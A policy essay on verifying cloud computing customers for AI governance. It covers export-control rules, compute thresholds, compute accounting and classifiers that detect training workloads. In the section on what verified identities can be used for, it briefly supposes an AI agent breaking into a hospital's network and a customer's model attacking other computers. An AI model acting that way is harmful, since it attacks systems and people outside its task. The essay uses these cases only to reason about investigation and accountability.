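It seems best to verify all large customers, whatever their nationality, and let governments decide afterwards which nationalities providers should report or refuse. If providers verified only foreign customers, those customers could easily avoid the check by renting through an American front company. The objection that Americans have a right to rent computers anonymously is much stronger for someone running a website than for a company spending $100 million on chips.

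### All cloud users, or only large AI users

The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered even small accounts because a rule for large customers alone would miss hackers, who need very little compute and can quickly move from one rented server to another.

Verifying every cloud customer for AI governance would mostly produce information about people who run shops, games and office software. Even a rule based only on chip type would exempt most customers, because ordinary web servers don't use AI chips.

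Egan and Heim's tiered arrangement, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones for the largest users, could serve both purposes, overseeing frontier AI and stopping hackers who rent servers. Problems arise when a government uses one purpose to justify checks that only the other calls for. It would have a poor reason to collect a shopkeeper's passport if its concern were frontier models, or to investigate an AI company's investors if its concern were hackers.

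### A provider's own AI division

Five leading developers together got roughly half of their compute from outside providers at the end of 2025. A verification scheme that counts only independent customers would not cover the other half. Heim and colleagues avoid this gap by counting a company such as Meta as a compute provider even though it mainly supplies itself.

Verification is difficult to apply in-house because it needs two parties. Nobody would learn anything if Google asked DeepMind for proof of incorporation. A duty to keep records can sensibly apply, however. Google would log how much compute each very large training job used, name the person responsible for it and keep the same records it keeps on Anthropic.

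Treating a cloud provider's in-house AI laboratory as a customer would remove some of the unfairness between DeepMind, which Google owns, and Anthropic. It would also stop companies from avoiding the rules by reorganising, since a laboratory might otherwise stop being a customer when it merged with its provider. But Google would still be reporting on itself, so a government that doubted its records would need an auditor, as it would if it doubted a developer's own account of its training.

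Export control doesn't have quite the same gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is located. If a Chinese group wants its own data center in Thailand, the restriction applies when it tries to buy the chips. The guidance allowed bona fide data center operators to keep using chips they already had, until further notice.

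### Clouds only, or landlords as well

A large AI site may involve more companies than the cloud provider and its customer. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security redesigned its authorisation programme for data centers in the AI Diffusion Rule partly because different parties might own the building, guard it, own the chips, run the cybersecurity and use the compute.

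Applying the rule to landlords as well would cover developers that own their chips but lease a building, whom a cloud-only rule misses. A landlord would notice a 30,000-chip cluster, because it would draw more than 37 megawatts, not counting cooling, if it used as much power per chip as Amazon's H100 cluster.

However, the landlord can't tell from an electricity bill whether the machines are doing AI work, and it may only be able to stop them by cutting power to the whole building. The 2024 proposal covered "dedicated" hosting, where a provider runs computers for a single client, but it probably would not have covered a company that supplies only space and power, because such a company doesn't rent out computing resources.

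A reasonable division of the work is for the data center landlord to identify the tenant and record the size of the lease, while whoever operates the chips does the remaining checks. A government would then know where to ask questions, at little extra cost, because landlords already sign long contracts with these tenants.

### Resellers

The 2024 proposal addressed resellers in the most detail. Commerce worried that hackers were renting through foreign resellers that kept no record of their customers' identities, so investigators with a court order found nothing to collect. According to Greenberg Traurig, the proposal defined a foreign reseller broadly, as any foreign person with an account who passes on the service "in whole or in part" to a third party.

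American resellers would have had the same duties as other American providers, though they could have adopted the identification programme of the company they bought from (Arnold & Porter, 2024). Foreign resellers would also have needed a written programme. Their American provider would have had to make sure they had one and give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the provider would also have had to take steps to close the account of any reseller that didn't maintain its programme.

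The rule required the American provider to make a foreign reseller verify its own clients or lose its supply. The provider didn't have to verify those clients itself. This is practical because the reseller deals with them directly and Commerce had no direct means of enforcing the rule against a foreign reseller. But the reseller makes money from every client it accepts, and the provider makes money from the reseller, so without an occasional independent check, both might accept a verification programme that was adequate only on paper.

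### Hard cases

The ultimate-parent test covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group, but the parent could try to avoid it by selling most of the subsidiary to friendly managers. According to National Law Review, the broader check on ownership and control stems from the bureau's concern about such "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". The duty, as quoted there, sets no minimum stake, so a cautious data center operator might record even a Chinese investor with 3 percent, although such a small stake wouldn't by itself make the customer a restricted company.

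Beneficial ownership is close to meaningless for a university consortium, because nobody owns shares in the universities. If ten universities share a cluster, one of them probably signs the contract, and the signatory may not know what a research group at another university is running. The provider could verify the signatory and ask for a list of members, with a named person responsible for any project that uses a large part of the cluster. Under the remote access rule, a Chinese member could matter even if a European university signed the contract, since that member would use some of the compute.

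When a start-up buys computing power through a reseller, the cloud provider may never learn the start-up's name. Under the 2024 proposal, a foreign reseller would have had to identify only its foreign clients, so it would have verified a French start-up but not an American one training an equally powerful model.

A contractor that trains a model for someone else will pass an identity check without lying. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the 2024 proposal's reporting duty already applied to training "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person. The remote access rule uses the phrase "to or for" a restricted company, where "for" has much the same effect. The word "to" appears to cover the reverse case, in which a Chinese contractor works on rented chips for a client in Amsterdam, because the contractor itself has access to the chips.

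A national laboratory is easy to identify, since its name and address are public. Collecting its directors' home addresses would add little and might create a security risk, particularly if the laboratory does weapons research. A government could exempt its own laboratories or verify them through an official contact. The 2024 proposal let Commerce exempt a type of account or customer if the provider showed that it followed good security practices. Foreign laboratories are a harder case. The remote access rule refers to "companies", while the Bureau of Industry and Security used "entities" in its May guidance on chip sales, which leaves some doubt about how the new rule treats a Chinese state laboratory or university.

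### When the provider can't see the customer's customer

The "to or for" wording settles who counts, but it is hard for the data center to apply. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a customer can trigger the rule by training models for a restricted company, supplying models to one, or just taking part in the training. In the opening example, the Malaysian data center would have to find out whether the start-up had any Chinese clients as well as the German bank, even though it has no contract with the start-up.

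In practice, a data center would have to get information about its customers' clients through contracts. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centers to amend their agreements with customers, who may need to amend agreements with their own customers. If a start-up rents computing power through a reseller, for example, it would tell the reseller who its relevant clients were, and the reseller would tell the data center. If the start-up has promised those clients confidentiality, it could instead certify that none of them is a restricted company, perhaps with confirmation from an outside auditor, but the data center would still have to trust the start-up or the auditor.

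*BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), tells companies to begin by deciding whether a transaction has any warning signs. Under the remote access rule, a data center's inability to explain who its customers are is one of those signs and can prevent it from getting new chips.

It is also unclear how much compute to count. Suppose the start-up rents 1,000 H100s, about 15.8 million units of aggregate TPP, and a Chinese client accounts for 5 percent of its work. If all the chips count as being "for" that client, the rental exceeds the 12 million limit. If only 5 percent count, the total is below 1 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it similarly unclear whether the access of several restricted companies using the same data center has to be added together. Ten unrelated Chinese firms with 100 H100s each would exceed the limit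 if their access were combined, but each would be far below it if counted separately.

The bureau's January 2026 rule on chip exports to China took a more direct approach. According to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must give the bureau a list of intended remote users who are located, or have an ultimate parent, in China, Russia or six other places. Such a list is manageable for a data center with a few tenants on long leases, but it would work badly for on-demand rental, where new customers arrive every hour.

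A data center that can't get reliable answers might refuse anyone with Chinese clients, or anyone who won't name their clients. That would protect its chip supply but exclude companies that the rule allows it to serve.

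## Setting the depth of checks by compute volume

Tracing a customer's owners, funding and clients takes time, and most customers give a provider no reason to do it. Egan and Heim propose basing the depth of checks on how much compute a customer uses. Every customer would go through a basic identity check, but only those using about as much compute as the leading developers would face a full investigation.

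### Why volume might stand for risk

The amount of compute a customer buys gives some indication of what the customer could build, and so of how much harm might follow if the customer were careless or malicious. It doesn't show whether the customer is honest. Heim and colleagues expect new capabilities and their risks to appear first in models that take a lot of compute to train. Banks already follow a similar volume rule. Egan and Heim note that banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day.

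Volume is also a practical measure because providers already track it for billing and the customers who would face full checks can afford them. Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold at the level of GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023, and cited an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4. If a full investigation cost $100,000, which is only a guess, it would add 0.2 percent to the cost of a $50 million project but double the cost of a $100,000 one.

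Interconnected argues against using volume as the trigger, at least when the aim is to stop foreign threats, because who the customer is matters most. A US regulator would surely want to know if a terrorist organisation or a blacklisted Chinese company ran even a tiny job on AI chips in an American firm's data center in the Emirates. Interconnected proposes that cloud firms constantly compare their customer lists with the government's lists of sanctioned companies and terrorist groups.

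This is a good argument against exempting small customers from every check, but a weaker one against using volume to decide who gets the expensive checks. Comparing a name with a list costs very little, so providers can do it for every customer and still reserve the expensive checks for large ones. A blacklisted group that rents under a new name would pass the name check, but investigating the owners of every small customer to find it would cost far more than anyone has proposed to spend.

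### Light checks for everyone, full checks near the frontier

Egan and Heim would build the light tier on the identity check that President Trump ordered in 2021. This tier would apply to every cloud customer, so it has to be cheap. The provider might ask who the customer is, confirm that the person or company exists and compare the name with government lists. The full tier would add questions about owners, purpose and funding. When a rich and determined customer may be hiding its identity, Heim and colleagues think the provider might have to check it the way banks check their riskiest customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners.

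A customer can move from the light tier to the full one mid-project, so Egan and Heim suggest warnings, for instance at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. The customer should complete the full checks before reaching 100 percent, or the provider ends its access.

Suppose a customer uses compute at a steady rate and would reach the threshold after 90 days. The provider gets the 50 percent warning on day 45 and the 80 percent warning on day 72, which leaves 18 days to finish the checks. That is probably enough for a company whose documents are in order. But a customer with ten times as many chips would reach the threshold in nine days. The provider would then have less than two days between the 80 percent warning and the cut-off, which is too little time to investigate a complicated ownership structure.

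Warnings based on percentages therefore leave the least time for the biggest customers. It would be better to start the full checks a fixed time, say 30 days, before the customer will reach the threshold at its current rate of use. If a new order would take the customer past the threshold in less than 30 days, the provider would finish the checks before switching on the chips.

Egan and Heim expect few surprises of this sort. Chips are scarce, so anyone who wants thousands of them has to ask in advance, and developers usually want one well-connected cluster instead of spare machines in several places. An order worth tens of millions of dollars also goes through a sales team. The warnings would matter mainly for customers that grow gradually or keep buying more than they planned. Egan and Heim would also have the provider reconsider a customer that buys more than its stated project should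 need.

### How a provider counts operations

Heim and colleagues call the necessary arithmetic compute accounting. In its simplest form it needs four numbers:

operations = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

Utilisation, the share of their peak rate that chips achieve, is often less than half because the chips wait for data and for each other. Bills don't show utilisation, so the provider has to assume or measure it.

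A training run of 10^26 operations that lasts 90 days at 34 percent utilisation needs about 38,000 H100s. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds, so each chip performs 10^15 × 0.34 × 7,776,000 operations, or about 2.6 × 10^21. The unknown company in the earlier example needed only 30,000 chips because it had 100 days and a utilisation of 40 percent.

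In a footnote, Heim and colleagues describe the same run, with the same chip, duration and utilisation, but give around 60,000 chips. They don't state a peak rate, so the reason for the difference isn't clear. At a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second, 60,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The run would need that many chips only if utilisation were about 21 percent or the chip's peak rate were about 6.3 × 10^14. The figure of 38,000 seems right, because the H100's rating under the export rules works out at 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second.

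The difference doesn't affect Heim and colleagues' argument, since very few customers could rent either number of chips. But it would matter to a provider that used the figure as a threshold. If the provider began full checks only at 60,000 H100s, a customer with 40,000 could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 85 days without triggering them.

The peak rate also depends on how many bits the developer uses for each number. The 10^15 rate is for 16-bit numbers. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, so a developer that could do all its training in 8 bits would need only about 19,000 chips. The provider couldn't tell from the bill which format the customer had used.

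Heim and colleagues distinguish this "theoretical" estimate from an "empirical" one, in which the provider measures what the hardware is doing. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they execute. A provider without access to these counters can look at electricity use or at the data moving between machines. Electricity use is only a rough guide, because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work a chip does. Even a perfect measurement gives only an upper limit for any single model, since the customer may have divided the chips among dozens of smaller jobs.

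An upper limit is good enough for deciding when to run a check. A provider that can't measure utilisation could assume 100 percent. In the 38,000-chip example, it would count 10^26 operations after 31 days instead of 90, so it would begin the checks much too early, but not too late. An error that large would be harder to accept in a report to the government about a particular training run.

### The remote access rule in the same units

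BIS uses total processing performance (TPP) to set the limit in its remote access rule. According to National Law Review, a chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, times the number of bits in each number. The rate is doubled because each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 when rates are measured in trillions per second. Dividing by 16 bits gives about 990 trillion operations per second, roughly the 10^15 used above. Because the formula multiplies by the number of bits, a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long has the same TPP at both lengths.

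The limit of 12 million TPP corresponds to 758 H100s. At 34 percent utilisation, they would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. That is a fiftieth of a training run of 10^26 operations, which would take them more than 12 years to finish.

The table compares this limit with several other official figures, assuming that H100s run at 34 percent utilisation and rent for $2 per chip-hour. The calculation for the 10-megawatt guidance also assumes that each chip uses as much power as those in Amazon's H100 cluster.

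| Official figure | H100s | Operations in 90 days | Rent for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access rule, 12 million TPP | 758 | 2 × 10^24 | $3.3 million |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 26.9 million TPP per customer per year without a licence | 1,700 | 4.5 × 10^24 | $7.3 million |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 operations | 3,800 | 10^25 | $16 million |
| BIS guidance of May 2025, closer scrutiny of data centers above 10 megawatts | At most 8,000 | 2 × 10^25 | $35 million |
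| New York's RAISE Act, 10^26 operations | 38,000 | 10^26 | $160 million |

A threshold of 10^26 operations is suited to finding developers at the frontier. The remote access limit is far too low for that to be its main purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security is also concerned with running models, which can take far fewer chips than training them. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026), which welcomes the rule, calls the limit "a very small cluster's worth" of compute and considers it low enough to catch companies that run models on a large scale but don't train them. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips when it estimates how much compute China can use for frontier training.

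A low limit could be justified even if training is the main worry. DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, which 758 H100s could perform in about four and a half months. If BIS wanted to stop the next model of that kind, it couldn't set the limit much higher.

BIS can also set a low limit because it counts only compute that goes to companies from certain countries. A law that required full checks on everyone who rented 758 H100s would apply to any start-up that spent $3.3 million renting chips over three months, and there are probably many such start-ups.

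But a data center has to look into who owns its customers to know which ones are restricted, and BIS expects it to do this for small customers too. Egan and Heim would use compute volume to decide whom to investigate, whereas BIS uses it only after the investigation, to decide whether a licence is needed. The 12 million limit therefore spares a data center some licences, but it saves much less verification work than Egan and Heim's threshold would.

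### Totals, rates and contracts as triggers

Egan and Heim would base the trigger for full checks on the total number of operations. Heim and colleagues would verify any customer seeking hardware that can train a frontier model efficiently, which is closer to a trigger based on the rate of operations. A provider could also base the trigger on the size of the contract. The same customer could meet one of these triggers but not another.

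A running total catches customers that accumulate compute slowly, however few chips they use at once. But the provider may learn about a customer only after it has used most of the compute. The total also has to cover a fixed period or a particular project, or every steady customer will eventually cross the threshold. A company that rented 10,000 H100s to run a translation service would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven months without training anything. OpenAI would reach it in two days with the fleet it had at the end of 2025, so the total wouldn't help a provider spot a new training run there. For a customer that large, a provider needs to know how much compute a single job used, which is a workload classification problem.

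A threshold based on the rate of computation lets a provider flag a customer on the first day. If the threshold is 38,000 H100s, the provider knows when it assigns the chips that the customer could complete a frontier training run within 90 days. This threshold would miss a customer that rented 20,000 chips for 170 days and performed just as many operations. It would also flag a customer that rented 38,000 chips for a weekend and performed only about 2 × 10^24 operations, but that mistake seems tolerable because few customers rent that many chips for a weekend and a provider might reasonably want to know who they are.

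The rate of compute use also helps when a customer trains part of a model with one provider and continues with another. Each provider might see a total below the threshold, but Heim and colleagues point out that either could notice the customer using compute fast enough for a frontier run. They want providers to estimate both the total and the rate for this reason.

The contract gives the earliest notice, before the customer has used any compute. It can overstate how much the customer will use, because companies sometimes reserve chips and leave them idle. It also doesn't help with customers that rent by the hour or repeatedly renew a small contract.

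It seems best to complete the checks at the contract stage where possible and to keep a running total of compute for all other customers. The rate trigger should then be well below 38,000 chips, perhaps 15,000, so that it also catches customers willing to wait most of a year. Some companies that never train a frontier model would also be checked, but they would only have to fill in forms and accept a delay.

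The remote access rule sets its limit as a rate, and National Law Review's list of the rule's elements includes no minimum duration. On a literal reading, a data center that gave a Chinese company 800 H100s for one afternoon would exceed the limit. BIS probably didn't have such cases in mind. But a rate suits its purpose better than a total would, because an exporter has to decide whether it needs a licence before anyone has used the chips. The exporter can estimate how many chips a data center will set aside for Chinese customers much more easily than how many operations those chips will perform.

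### Are there really few customers in the middle?

Egan and Heim expected most customers to use tiny amounts of compute, far below the threshold, and a few to exceed it from the start. They based this on the huge differences in compute between AI systems and the cost of the largest ones, but had no data on actual customers. If they were right, the threshold's exact position would hardly matter, because almost no customers would be near it.

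No provider has published a list of its customers by size, so the known cases from 2024 to 2026 are the next best evidence. The table converts them into operations, using the same 34 percent utilisation and 90 days, except that Shenzhen University's figure covers its whole budget. It assumes that Moonshot wanted B200s, which have a TPP of 36,000, and that Tencent's chips would have been as fast as H100s.

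| Customer | Compute | Multiple of 10^26 operations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | 14,000 chip-hours | 0.0002 | Bought in 2024 |
| University of Science and Technology of China | 4,000 A100s | 0.035 | Supplied after a 2024 tender |
| Moonshot | 8,000 Blackwell chips | 0.5 | In talks in 2026 |
| Apex, for one Megaspeed agreement | 44,820 petaflops | 1.2 | Agreed, delivery unconfirmed |
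| Reflection AI | About 46,000 H100-equivalents | 1.2 | Renting in 2026 |
| Tencent | 100,000 chips | 2.6 | Cancelled in November 2026 |
| Anthropic, all providers together | 1.2 million H100-equivalents | 32 | In use at the end of 2025 |

There is no obvious gap in customer size around 10^26. Three of the seven customers are within about a factor of two of it, and Moonshot would have been almost exactly at the 50 percent warning after 90 days. The sample is very small, and it is far from random because journalists and investigators look for Chinese customers and large sums. Some of the compute was never delivered. Oracle, for example, cancelled Tencent's lease after US officials raised concerns, according to ChinaTalk. But these companies did want that much compute, so customers of intermediate size do exist.

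Egan and Heim still seem right that the largest customers account for a very large share of the compute. ChinaTalk reports that three sites in Johor, Malaysia, have about 94 percent of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne, which runs two of those sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a single customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. BIS expects its new rule to add only about a hundred licence applications a year, even with a limit as low as 758 H100s. A full check on every customer near the frontier therefore looks manageable.

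The customers in the middle make the exact threshold more important than Egan and Heim expected. If a government lowered it from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 operations, it might also cover companies like Moonshot and a number of ordinary start-ups. A customer just under the threshold also has a reason to stay there. The warnings at 50 and 80 percent would hardly be necessary if all customers were tiny or huge, but with customers in the middle they become one of the more useful parts of the design.

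### Does a fixed number keep its meaning?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for compute thresholds to work well. Interconnected similarly called a compute threshold too fast-moving a target in 2023. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models deserve a closer look, but they don't think compute alone should determine what precautions a developer must take.

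Customer verification needs only the kind of filter that Heim and Koessler defend. If the threshold wrongly catches a harmless company, that company has to explain who owns it. The more serious problem is a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, and here the recent evidence supports Hooker. DeepSeek's V3, for example, is a strong model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories are closer to American ones in model capability than in compute. It mentions the advantage of following someone else's path, the possibility of stolen weights, and distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. A developer that relies on these methods can build a strong model without using enough compute to look like a frontier customer.

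Large amounts of compute still matter, however, even with better algorithms. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s in large clusters abroad in November 2026, nearly two years after DeepSeek published V3. If efficient training were a good substitute for chips, these companies would presumably have avoided the expense and legal trouble. Developers seem to use the savings from better algorithms to build still better models. Compute is therefore still a fairly good guide to which companies are at the frontier, but a worse guide to which models are dangerous.

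Egan and Heim wanted the compute threshold to be reviewed regularly. More efficient training might justify lowering it, while a society better able to cope with powerful models might justify raising it. They also expected the compute used in training to keep doubling every six to twelve months, so a fixed threshold would apply to more and more developers.

Different aims call for moving the threshold in opposite directions. Suppose a government chose 10^26 operations in 2023 because it feared the capabilities of models trained with that much compute. If better algorithms halved the compute needed every year, which is only an assumption, the same capabilities would take 1.25 × 10^25 operations by 2026. The threshold would have to fall to that level, and a customer could cross it by spending about $20 million on renting H100s over 90 days.

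Now suppose the government chose 10^26 to find out who was at the frontier. With training compute doubling every six to twelve months, it would have to raise the threshold to between 8 × 10^26 and 6.4 × 10^27 by 2026. After three years, the two aims would require thresholds at least 64 times apart. Regular review can't settle which threshold to use unless the government first decides which aim it has. It could also use both, with moderate checks above the lower threshold and full checks above the higher one, but then more than a handful of customers would be affected.

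The effect of the remote access limit changes over time for a different reason. BIS defined the limit by the chips' total processing performance (TPP), so better algorithms let a restricted company do more within the same 12 million TPP. As chips improve, fewer of them are needed to exceed the limit. It takes 758 H100s but only 334 B200s, 223 B300s, or four racks of Nvidia's GB300 system. If BIS doesn't change the number, a single rack of some future chip may exceed it. A data center running one such rack for a Chinese customer would then face the same licence requirement as a site running thousands of chips for such a customer.

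## What a government could do with verified identities

Suppose a cloud provider has verified a large customer and recorded its name, its owners and a running total of its compute. These records improve safety only if someone uses them. A government could use them in at least six ways, which differ a lot in how much the provider has to know beyond the customer's name.

### Four roles for a provider

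Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. Airlines already play similar roles. They maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes deny boarding.

As a securer, the provider locks the building, runs firewalls and keeps customers' machines separate, partly to prevent the theft of model weights. It can do all this for an anonymous customer. Heim and colleagues think ordinary security, done well, stops opportunistic attackers but is almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. They suggest stricter standards for providers that can host frontier training, and these standards would depend on the size of the cluster, not on who rents it.

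As a record keeper, the provider stores information about its customers and their usage without analysing it. A government could use some of this information without names, such as anonymous totals that show whether universities are falling behind companies in access to compute. It needs names only to connect the usage to someone accountable for it.

A provider acting as a verifier checks who the customer is and whether the customer's activity matches what it has said, while one acting as an enforcer limits or ends the customer's access. Without knowing who the customer is, a provider can still measure a job or switch off a machine, but it can't tell which developer's report to compare the job with, and it will struggle to keep out a banned company that opens a new account.

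### Six uses for the records

The table ranks the six uses by the least that a provider must know.

| Use | Record | Who acts | What follows | Least the provider must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying sanctions and export lists | Names of the customer and its owners | Provider | Refusal or a licence application | Name |
| Tracing responsibility after an incident | Customer file and log of who had which machines | Investigators | A lawsuit, prosecution or repair | Name |
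| Suspending access in an emergency | Current assignment of machines | Provider, on an official's order | The customer's jobs stop | Name, or just the account |
| Seeing who could be training at scale | Name and chip-hours | Officials | Questions to the customer | Name and volume |
| Making access conditional | Name, size of order and proof of notification | Provider | No chips until the proof arrives | Name and volume |
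| Checking a developer's report | Chip-hours and technical data | Regulator | Confirmation or an inquiry | Name and volume, often the workload too |

### What a name is enough for

American firms generally may not do business with anyone on the US sanctions list, so a provider that finds a customer on it has to refuse even a small order. Applying export rules can require knowing more than the customer's identity. The remote access rule also depends on the volume of computing, and its exemption for recommender systems depends on the workload.

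The remote access rule also lets the Bureau of Industry and Security restrict a single worrying customer without first writing a rule that covers all similar customers. WilmerHale explains that the bureau can notify an individual company that it needs a licence to send specified items to a particular person or destination.

Verified identities also help investigators after an incident. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network from an internet address that belongs to a cloud provider. Investigators obtain a warrant, and the provider looks up which account was using that address at the time. If the provider verified the customer, investigators can trace the account to a company that a court can hold liable, whereas an unverified account may lead only to a stolen credit card.

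Heim and colleagues want legislation to require providers to keep the relevant records, because a developer breaking the law may not keep its own. But in the hospital case, this would help only if the provider also checked its small customers.

Tracing a model back to the people who trained it is harder. If someone published a dangerous model anonymously, investigators would have to estimate when it was trained and how many chips were used, then look for customers whose records fit. The list of matches might be short for a frontier model, but it could include thousands of companies for a smaller one.

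In an emergency, a provider can suspend an account without knowing the owner's name. Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible because providers already do it. A verified name mainly helps with the next steps, such as finding the customer's other accounts, warning other providers and reaching the engineers responsible.

Suspending an account is a crude measure. If one of a customer's models is attacking other computers while another runs a hospital's booking system, suspension stops both. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider currently can't single out a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. The provider could instead reduce the number of chips the customer can use while it investigates, but that might slow the booking system too.

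A government also needs the legal power to order a suspension. In 2024 Heim and colleagues found no explicit US authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later. Existing powers over foreign customers didn't cover risks from models developed in the US either. The remote access rule doesn't appear to create such a general power, because it works through chip licences.

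Heim and colleagues say that such a power should come with an appeals process. A mistake that left 30,000 chips idle, at $2 an hour each, would cost the customer $1.44 million a day.

### What a name and a volume are enough for

Executive Order 14110 required the owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's existence and location. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, for clusters with fast internal networks. From these reports, the government would have learned where the biggest clusters were, but not necessarily who was using them.

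A list of each provider's largest customers would fill that gap. Officials would probably recognise most of the customers and could ask the others what they were building and how they tested it. Egan and Heim hope that such contact would also teach the government more about AI, knowledge it will need if it later wants to regulate the technology well.

The list would include some companies that only ran large inference services. This would be a serious problem if the government fined all the companies on the list that had failed to report a training run, but not if it only telephoned them.

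A government can also make access to computing power conditional on notification. Suppose a law requires developers to notify an agency before any training run above 10^26 operations. The developer sends the notice, receives a confirmation and shows it to the provider, which checks that it is genuine before giving the developer access to the chips. The provider needs to know the customer's name and the size of the order, but it doesn't have to judge whether the model is safe.

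Providers could check safety practices in the same way. Egan and Heim suggested that if the government made the leading companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, providers could seek confirmation that a customer was following them. For example, a provider might ask for an auditor's certificate. It could tell whether the certificate was real but would have to trust the auditor's work.

This sort of advance control needs a stronger justification than a record kept for later reference. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim and colleagues argue that penalties after the fact are appropriate for many of the problems AI will cause, and that advance controls should be reserved for harms too large for anyone to compensate, such as a catastrophe. That seems right, because a start-up whose model helped someone cause a pandemic might be easy to trace but could never pay for the damage.

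A customer might avoid the condition by claiming that it only wants to run existing models. Heim and colleagues propose that providers watch for signs of training among large customers that make this claim. Providers would then need to know something about the workload as well as the customer's identity.

### Checking what a developer has reported

A government can sometimes use provider records to confirm a developer's report without any information about the workload. Suppose a developer says that it has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its only provider has rented it 10,000 H100s for 50 days. Running at full speed throughout, the chips could have performed at most 4.3 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit, or about 8.6 × 10^25 in the faster 8-bit format. Both figures are below 10^26, so the developer can't have crossed the threshold on those chips.

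If the developer had rented 40,000 H100s for 100 days, the chips would have performed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilisation. The developer might have broken the rule, or it might have trained three smaller models and used the remaining compute to serve users. A government can use chip-hours alone to rule out a violation, but not to show that a large customer trained a particular model.

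Heim and colleagues suggest that the developer declare how it divided its compute and that the provider check whether actual usage is consistent with the declaration. If it isn't, the provider can ask for an explanation or refer the case to the regulator. They compare the procedure to selective tax audits. Few developers would face a check at any given time, but all would know that the records existed.

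The comparison is less convincing when the provider has a financial interest in the developer, as Amazon has in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that closely linked companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both gain from rapid progress. They recommend outside scrutiny of these arrangements and whistleblower protections. Without such safeguards, it is fairly weak evidence when a provider's report matches its partner's.

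### What providers can infer about a workload

Compute accounting relies on billing records, which are very difficult for a customer to falsify. Providers also collect data on electricity use and network traffic to keep the machines working, and some measure how busy each chip is. By design, providers typically can't inspect the customer's code or data.

Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to be recognisable by its fairly constant use of tens of thousands of chips, regular communication between them, and little traffic to the internet. In six interviews, commercial providers said they often collected this kind of data to improve their services.

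Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95 percent accuracy, after being trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster. Deciding whether a customer is training a frontier model is a somewhat different task.

They also give three reasons to doubt that such results would carry over to a commercial cloud. First, researchers mostly produced the data by running the jobs themselves, so the software and datasets were probably more uniform than those of real customers. Second, the studies covered few types and sizes of cluster. Third, even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

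Newer classifiers are better but haven't removed these doubts. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power and temperature. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine kinds of chip, but did much worse on the hardest disguised jobs. They too ran the jobs themselves, on at most eight chips at a time, far fewer than in a frontier cluster.

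In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models their classifier hadn't seen. They used a physical probe that recorded the hardware's electrical activity, so a provider couldn't apply their method to its existing records.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other jobs. Those false alarms matter because most jobs aren't training runs. If a provider applied the classifier to 10 training runs and 1,000 other jobs, it would get about 10 correct reports and 31 false alarms, so about three-quarters of its reports would be wrong.

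The provider can avoid most of these mistakes by checking the size of each job first. If only 20 of the other jobs were large enough to matter, it would expect fewer than one false alarm. It could then ask the customer about any job that looked suspicious before telling a regulator. Heim and colleagues propose a similar combination of size limits, customer declarations, automatic checks and follow-up investigations.

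Other researchers are less optimistic about classification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that classifying work from measures such as power consumption is probably difficult when a state may be trying to cheat. It suggests that temporary access to the code could help by giving inspectors correctly labelled examples, but a cloud customer would find that much more intrusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as AI methods change.

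Classification therefore seems good enough to help a provider decide which large customers to question, but not to justify a penalty by itself.

### What is a name worth without other rules?

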